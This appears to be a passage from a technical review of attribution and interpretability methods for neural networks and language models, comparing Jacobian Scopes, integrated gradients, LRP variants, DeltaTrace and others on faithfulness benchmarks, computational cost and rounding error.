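*Jacobian Scopes* tested its three attribution methods, called Scopes, on two datasets and six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. One dataset, LAMBADA, consists of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the distant context. The other consists of German sentences with English translations. The test replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. For Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, the average fall was 0.26 for random tokens, 1.19 for integrated gradients, 1.28 for gradient times input, 1.30 for Semantic Scope and 1.32 for the other two Scopes.

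Here gradient times input is far better than random and close to the best method, the opposite of the single-cell result. A difference in the method probably explains much of the conflict. *Jacobian Scopes* multiplies each entry of the embedding by its derivative and then takes the norm (length) of the resulting vector. The usual version adds up the entries, so positive and negative ones cancel and the total has a sign. The sizes of the derivatives may well show which tokens matter even where the signed totals are unreliable. The two studies also differ in their models, data and tests, and neither compared the two versions directly.

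Multiplying by the input also brought no consistent benefit. Semantic Scope, which uses only the length of the gradient, did slightly better than gradient times input in some settings and slightly worse in others. The scores add up exactly to the output only with the multiplication, but this test does not depend on their sum.

The paper reports that a Scope significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, the comparison used the best of three Scopes and the better of two baselines, chosen on the same passages as the significance test, which favors the Scopes. Many of the differences are also small, such as 0.036 for Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, where all of these methods differed from random removal by about 1. The study included no LRP method.

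The one significant loss was on translation with Gemma 3 4B, and it disappeared when the paper used a padding token instead of zeros:

| Replacement | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input (length) | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| Padding token | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Temperature Scope went from last to first among the four methods. The model, text and rankings were the same in both rows, so the choice of replacement alone caused the reversal.

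Integrated gradients uses zeros as its baseline, but it does not always do well when zeros are the replacement. For the smaller Gemma 3 1B on LAMBADA, it scored 0.69 with zeros, far behind gradient times input at 1.56. With the padding token, the two were level at 0.81 and 0.80, and random removal scored 0.63. On the Llama and Qwen models, the best Scope stayed level with or ahead of the baseline methods under both replacements, so the problem does not affect every model equally.

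### Finding the components that matter

Arora and colleagues provide the broadest comparison for internal components, using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and model. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and choosing the right name in a sentence, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each test item is a pair of texts with different answers.

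The benchmark keeps a share of the top-ranked components, from 0.1% up to all of them, and gives the rest their values from the second text. It measures how much higher the model scores the first answer, which is the right one, than the second. This difference is scaled to be 0 when every component has its value from the second text and 1 when the model is intact. The main score is the area under the curve of the scaled difference against the share of components kept. It can exceed 1 because some subsets produce a larger difference than the whole model does. A random order gets about 0.25, mostly because large subsets score well whichever components they contain.

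Arora and colleagues point out two problems with this score. Very high values at some sizes can make up for failures at others, and large subsets count for most of the area. They therefore added a second measure, compactness. It records how often the model still prefers the right answer, and averages over subset sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small subsets count for more. With whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, the averages on the validation data were:

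| Method | Main score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP with derivatives through the attention weights | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The two LRP-modified forms again do better than plain gradient times input, but their scores differ far more than they did on single cells. RelP freezes the attention weights, so it gives no credit for directing attention, which could be decisive in the task with names. On GPT-2 small, RelP scored 0.25, the same as a random order, and letting derivatives through the attention weights raised this to 1.41. The same change left the score at 0.25 on Qwen 2.5 0.5B and lowered it from 1.11 to 0.41 on Llama 3.1 8B. AttnLRP, which has its own rule for the attention weights, scored between 1.35 and 1.88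 on all of these models.

RelP scored low on the benchmark, although its own paper reported a high correlation with true effects for GPT-2 Large. Both results can hold because the paper compared RelP's estimates with the effects of single replacements, whereas the benchmark replaces many components at once. A method could estimate one kind of single effect perfectly and still do badly on the benchmark. On GPT-2 small, ranking components by the measured effect of inserting the second text's value into the first text's run scored 1.55, but ranking them by the measured effect of restoring one original value at a time in the second text's run scored only 0.33.

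The choice of task also affects the size of the gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues added four tasks on subject–verb agreement and four on arithmetic. On the agreement tasks, the two methods were practically equal, with scores of 1.10 to 1.26 for gradient times input and 1.09 to 1.25 for AttnLRP. These tasks alone would have given no reason to modify the gradient. On every arithmetic task, however, gradient times input scored 0.14, slightly below a random order, while AttnLRP scored between 0.72 and 1.19. In the original benchmark tasks, the weaker gradient methods disagreed with the better ones mainly about MLP blocks and much less about attention heads.

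With individual MLP neurons as the components, the gap narrowed and the two measures gave different rankings. These are averages over the same eight tasks:

| Method | Main score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 6.22 | 0.56 |

Integrated gradients has the lowest main score and the highest compactness. It is good at finding a small set of neurons that preserves the answer, but the larger sets it selects favour the answer less strongly. AttnLRP scores higher than gradient times input on both measures.

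Matryoshka attribution learns its ranking of components by training and has the best result on the main score. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each step, the method draws a random number k and turns the scores into a mask with values between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with a mask value of 0.8 keeps 80% of its own value and takes the other 20% from the second text. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model's output still favors the first answer.

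Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first update with plain gradient descent is, on average, a form of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path. Without learning, the method scored 1.33 on heads and MLP blocks, about the same as AttnLRP and integrated gradients. The rest of its lead comes from training that closely matches the test. This makes it good at finding sufficient subsets, but its scores do not decompose any output, since adding the same number to all of them does not change the result.

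### Propagating finite changes

An attribution method can be matched to the test through training or by building the token replacement into the decomposition itself. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a version with an end-of-text token in place of every context token under study, then divides the measured difference in a stored response's log-probability among the tokens.

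DeltaTrace does not have to freeze any factor. For an activation function, it uses the same average slope as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, with the masked prompt as the reference. For a product, it multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's reference and original values. Suppose two factors are both 1 in the reference and become 2 and 3 in the original, so their product rises by 5. DeltaTrace assigns 1 × 2 = 2 to the first factor and 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the second, which add up to 5. Ordinary derivatives at the original values would give 3 and 4, a total of 7.

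In attention, this assigns credit to both the values and the attention weights for their changes, and passes the weights' credit back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The contributions still sum exactly, but to the difference in output between the two runs rather than to the output itself.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3 8B with 1,243 examples in 13 tasks. The tasks involve finding key–value pairs hidden in a long text, following a chain of variable assignments, or answering questions that combine several facts. In one test, they replaced the top-ranked tokens with end-of-text tokens in 20 steps and measured the area under the curve of the response's score. A lower area is better, and DeltaTrace had the lowest in 10 of the 13 tasks. In another test, they measured how much of the known evidence was among the top-ranked tokens or sentences.

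AttnLRP's results on the two tests are hard to reconcile at first sight:

| Method | HotpotQA, evidence found | HotpotQA, deletion area | Variable chains, evidence found | Variable chains, deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 87.5% | 0.155 | 79.0% | 0.335 |
| DeltaTrace | 85.4% | 0.028 | 87.8% | 0.113 |
| FlashTrace | 75.0% | 0.033 | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Masking one part at a time | 35.4% | 0.133 | 30.0% | 0.416 |

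(HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one passage. FlashTrace is an earlier method that follows importance backwards through long responses. The last two columns average four tasks.)

On HotpotQA, AttnLRP was the best of seven methods at finding the evidence and the worst on the deletion test. It led DeltaTrace by only one question out of 48 in the first test, but its deletion area was more than five times as large as DeltaTrace's, so the results of the two tests do conflict.

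The design of the tests may explain these results. The evidence test for HotpotQA adds up each sentence's positive token scores and checks whether all the necessary sentences rank near the top, while the deletion test ranks individual tokens. AttnLRP could therefore pick the right sentences but rank the wrong words first within them. The tests on variable chains also differ in that the evidence test explained only the answer tokens, while the deletion test scored the entire response, including the reasoning.

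DeltaTrace also has a built-in advantage in the deletion test. The test ends with a fully masked prompt, and DeltaTrace uses that same prompt, filled with the same end-of-text token, as its reference. DeltaTrace therefore explains exactly the drop that the test measures, while AttnLRP explains a score without reference to that prompt. Replacing tokens with a padding token or with plausible other words would show how much of DeltaTrace's lead depends on this match, but Liang and colleagues did not test this. They also left out gradient times input and integrated gradients.

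DeltaTrace found more of the evidence than any of the six other methods in all ten retrieval and variable-chain tasks. This advantage is harder to attribute to the replacement, because the evidence test does not alter the prompt. The two tests disagreed when a prompt asked for eight hidden values at once. DeltaTrace found 13.6% of the evidence and FlashTrace 7.7%, but FlashTrace did better at deletion, with a smaller area (0.352 against 0.429).

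Masking parts of the prompt one at a time did poorly at both, although it measures real effects instead of estimating them. Saturation is a likely reason. When two sentences contain the same clue, removing only one of them changes the output little.

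## What the computation costs

Gradient times input takes one forward pass and one backward pass no matter how many features the input has, while masking a prompt one part at a time takes a separate run of the model for each part.

### One output takes one backward pass

The backward pass takes little computation because it starts from the output, so each step multiplies a single row by a matrix. In the example network at (2, 1), it multiplies the row (2, −1, 1) by the ReLU mask to get (2, −1, 0), then by the hidden layer's weights to get (1, 3). A program that started from the input would have to multiply whole matrices together. With 3,072 units in every layer, a row times a matrix takes 9.4 million multiplications, while a matrix times a matrix takes 29 billion.

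The same pass gives the bias contributions. The intermediate row (2, −1, 0) holds the derivatives with respect to the three hidden sums, which equal the derivatives with respect to the hidden biases. Multiplying these derivatives by the biases −1, 1 and 0 gives −2, −1 and 0. PyTorch normally discards the intermediate rows, so the user has to request them. It returns a gradient for each bias parameter, but in a convolution that gradient is a total over all positions, which is enough to check the sum but not to draw a map such as FullGrad's. The implicit biases of batch normalisation are not parameters, so computing their contributions also requires the intermediate rows.

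For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and a classifier with 1,000 classes, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Calculation | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, one class | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, one class, 20 steps | 20 | 20 |
| Removing each pixel in turn, all classes | 50,177 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, all classes | 1 | 1,000 |

Each forward pass computes every logit, so removing pixels covers all classes, but it is still by far the slowest method. People therefore usually remove pixels in groups. To estimate Shapley values, Achtibat and colleagues divided each image into about 100 patches and still needed 2,000 altered images per explanation. They also point out that a perturbation method has to be rerun for every hidden layer, whereas one backward pass gives the derivatives at all layers.

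With integrated gradients, using fewer steps also makes the sum less accurate. In the example network, the exact attributions from a baseline of zeros are 0.67 and 2.33, which add up to 3. With 20 evenly spaced steps, the usual formula gives 0.8 and 2.4, a total of 3.2. With 200 steps, the total is 3.02. Gradient times input has no such error because it uses the gradient at only one point.

### Every output at once

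A full Jacobian has one row per output, and each row takes one backward pass. Software can run many of these passes in parallel, but this takes more memory. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021), in *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks*, tried this on 13 networks, and the calculation ran out of memory on all of them with 1,000 outputs and colour images of 400 × 400 pixels.

Attribution graphs also need many backward passes, one for each unit to be explained. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) puts several units in one batch for its LRP-based graphs, so 1,000 units in batches of 50 need only 20 passes. Batching saves time by using the GPU more fully, though the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

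The detached Jacobian reproduces the output embedding once the gates, denominators and attention weights are frozen. Computing it for Llama 3.2 3B takes 3,072 backward passes. Each pass gives one row of every token's matrix, so a longer prompt makes each pass slower but doesn't require more passes. Storage does grow with the prompt, because each token has its own matrix of 3,072 × 3,072 entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrices take up 38 MB for one token, about 300 MB for eight and 38 GB for a thousand.

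Golden reports that this calculation took about 10 seconds for eight tokens in single precision, on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. That is roughly 3 milliseconds per row. Golden also reports 20 seconds for the same prompt on Qwen 3 14B in double precision, on a GPU with 40 GB. That description seems incomplete, because 14 billion weights at eight bytes each take 112 GB. Either part of the model was outside the GPU's memory or the weights had lower precision.

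One backward pass from a single token's logit, with the same factors frozen, is enough to explain that logit. It gives 3,072 derivatives per input token, or 98 KB for eight tokens. The full matrices are needed only for questions about the whole output embedding, such as what its main directions are.

### Products with the Jacobian

The Jacobian-vector product Ju gives one feature's contribution to every output, where u is an input vector that contains only that feature. Balestriero and Baraniuk found a quick way to compute it for ReLU networks and others that are affine within each region. Their program runs the network on the actual input and records which units are active. It then runs the network on u and on an input of zeros, with the same units held active, and subtracts the output for zeros from the output for u.

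In the example network at (2, 1), h₁ and h₂ are active. Holding them active, u = (2, 0) gives the output −0.5 and zeros give −2.5. The difference is 2, which is x₁'s contribution. The run on zeros also gives the total of the bias contributions. (The theorem in the paper prints a slightly different formula, f(x) − fₓ(u − x), which has a sign error: the last term should be fₓ(x − u). The procedure in its implementation section is correct.)

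The program runs all three inputs through the network in one batch and needs no software to compute derivatives. On average, it was about twice as fast as the fastest alternative, ranging from 1.1 to 7 times as fast depending on the network. For VGG-16 with small images, it took 5 milliseconds instead of 14.

Products with the Jacobian J and its transpose also make it possible to find J's leading singular vectors without building the matrix. The procedure starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by J, then by the transpose of J. The second multiplication takes one backward pass. Each round multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of the singular value. If the two largest singular values are 10 and 1, the component along the first direction grows by 100 times as much as the component along the second in every round, so v soon points almost exactly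 along the first. Lanczos iteration speeds this up by combining the vectors from earlier rounds, which also gives estimates of several leading directions at once.

Golden used Lanczos iteration on Gemma 3 4B to find the top 16 singular vectors for prompts of up to 100 tokens. The method handled more than 400 tokens on an 80 GB GPU when computing only the top singular vector for each token. For a matrix the size of Llama 3.2 3B's, storing 16 pairs of singular vectors and their singular values takes about 98,000 numbers, compared with 9.4 million for the full matrix. However, a matrix rebuilt from these 16 pairs gives only an approximation of the output.

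Balestriero and Baraniuk used a related method that repeats the products for a group of vectors and keeps the vectors perpendicular to each other. On a U-Net, an image-to-image network, ten rounds took 3.1 seconds to find the leading direction for 100 inputs, and 16 seconds to find the 50 leading directions for ten inputs.

### Running LRP

LRP software usually modifies the backward pass. Zennit, a PyTorch library, attaches to each layer a function that applies an LRP rule and passes relevance down in place of the gradient. LXT, the library for AttnLRP, builds on Zennit. Alternatively, software can compute LRP as a modified gradient by treating certain factors in the forward pass as constants and then computing ordinary gradient times input.

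Arras and colleagues wrote a small library, LRPx, that works in this second way and has to change only the nonlinear layers. They timed AttnLRP in LRPx and LXT on 1,000 sentences. LRPx was 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B.

Software that attaches rules to layers needs a new rule for every new type of layer, and people can invent any number of types. A transformer's attention layer, for example, combines matrix products, a softmax and several reshaping steps, and variants combine them differently. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) reports that LXT supported a short list of model families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and needed a modified copy of each model's code.

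DynamicLRP attaches propagation rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep learning software already records these operations in a graph so that it can compute derivatives, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards. Its rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, or 99.92%. The models included image classifiers, language models, speech recognisers and Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention. Of the 25 missing operations, 24 were instances of the same array-splitting operation in Mamba.

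The main difficulty is that the graph stores only the values needed to compute derivatives. The derivative of a + b with respect to either number is 1, so the software does not keep a or b, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it leaves a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a stored value. It then recomputes a and b from that value, divides the relevance and passes the shares down through the operations it had skipped. Lee and Millan Arias prove that this adds at most about one forward pass of computation. The extra memory grows with the number of placeholders, which was 243 in the language model RoBERTa-large and 798 in another, Flan-T5-large.

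They measured speed and memory on a vision transformer and on VGG-16:

| Network | Method | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Gradient times input | 59.9 | 2.1 GB |
| Vision transformer | AttnLRP (LXT) | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| Vision transformer | DynamicLRP | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG-16 | Plain gradient | 156.8 | 0.89 GB |
| VGG-16 | LRP (Zennit) | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
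| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |

Achtibat and colleagues describe AttnLRP as about as efficient as a single backward pass. They are right about the number of passes, but in the vision transformer test AttnLRP ran at a tenth of the speed of gradient times input. Judging by the LRPx timings, some of the gap is due to the software. The test also used the gamma rule, which needs extra matrix multiplications to treat positive and negative terms differently. LXT probably uses little memory because it doesn't keep the full graph. Integrated gradients needed more than 12 GB on the same network, and the memory limit slowed it so much that Lee and Millan Arias give no speed for it.

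DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP on the vision transformer and did slightly better than Zennit on VGG-16 (1.77 against 1.69) in tests that blurred the most and least relevant parts of an image. The 99.92% coverage figure measures how many operations have a rule, not how good the rules are. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on four models. For the vision transformer, they chose settings to imitate AttnLRP, including a γ of 130 for convolutions.

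The suggested rule for addition is also questionable. It divides relevance in proportion to absolute size, as does Bach and colleagues' example of a rule that is complete but useless. As a result, LRP no longer equals gradient times input in a ReLU network with residual connections.

### Scoring every component of a language model

A backward pass saves the most computation when there are many things to score. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method (LTP) that scores every attention head and MLP neuron in one forward and one backward pass. LTP starts with the weights that turn the final residual stream into the chosen token's logit, and carries them backwards through the model.

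They compared it with activation patching, which replaces one component at a time and runs the model again, and with DePass, which splits the hidden values into one part per component and carries all the parts forward. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Short factual prompts | Questions about a passage | Peak memory, passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 14.9 s | 5,371 s | 15.6 GB |
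| DePass | 14.9 s | 5,452 s | 17.2 GB |
| LTP | 5.0 s | 129 s | 17.5 GB |

LTP was about 3 times as fast on short prompts and more than 40 times as fast on passages. It used slightly more memory on the passages because it has to keep the values from the forward pass. Jantsch and colleagues warn that storing these values becomes a burden for very large models or very long texts.

The comparison shows the benefit of working backwards more than any advantage specific to LTP, since the timings include no other method that needs only one backward pass. By default, LTP splits each gated product equally between its two factors, and in attention it gives half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. AttnLRP uses the same shares and treats the softmax the same way, so an efficient version of it should take about as long as LTP.

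LTP's scores for the input tokens do not add up to the logit either, because the softmax step absorbs some of the relevance. On 200 prompts, the normalised gap between the summed scores and the logit was 0.73 for LTP and 1.01 for gradient times input.

### Rounding

Rounding makes a mathematically exact sum approximate on a computer. Half precision keeps about three significant digits, single precision about seven and double precision about sixteen. Golden reports relative reconstruction errors that follow this pattern, at about 10⁻³ in half precision, 10⁻⁶ in single and 10⁻¹³ in double.

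Repeating the calculation at higher precision is a simple way to find mistakes in a program. If the gap between the sum and the output shrinks, it comes from rounding. If the gap stays the same, the program has probably omitted a bias or failed to freeze a factor.

Rounding errors matter more when large terms cancel. In the earlier model y = x₁ + 1000x₂ − 1000x₃, with x₁ = 0.2 and the other two inputs at 1, the correct total is 0.2. Half precision rounds 1000.2 to 1000, so adding the terms from left to right gives 0 and loses the contribution of x₁.

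Rankings are less sensitive to rounding. Arras and colleagues used double precision for most of their models, but for Llama 3.2 3B they used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits than half precision. They found that precision had almost no effect on how well the attributions picked out the right word.

Small denominators are a problem for programs that carry out LRP's divisions explicitly. A term of 10 in a sum of 0.0001 has a share of 100,000, which exceeds the half-precision maximum of 65,504. Adding a stabiliser of 10⁻⁹ doesn't help, because it rounds to zero in half precision. Computing LRP as a modified gradient avoids many of these divisions. For Swish, for example, dividing the output by the input fails when the input is zero, but the frozen gate gives the correct value, sigmoid(0) = 0.5.

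Softmax needs more care because its outputs are not zero when its inputs are. Two equal scores of 0.001 give attention weights of 0.5 each, so dividing output by input gives a factor of 500. At scores of 0.0001 the factor is 5,000, although the attention weights are the same. Achtibat and colleagues report that earlier versions of LRP for transformers could become numerically unstable at this step. Their rule multiplies by the score instead of dividing by it, so a score's relevance shrinks to zero as the score does.
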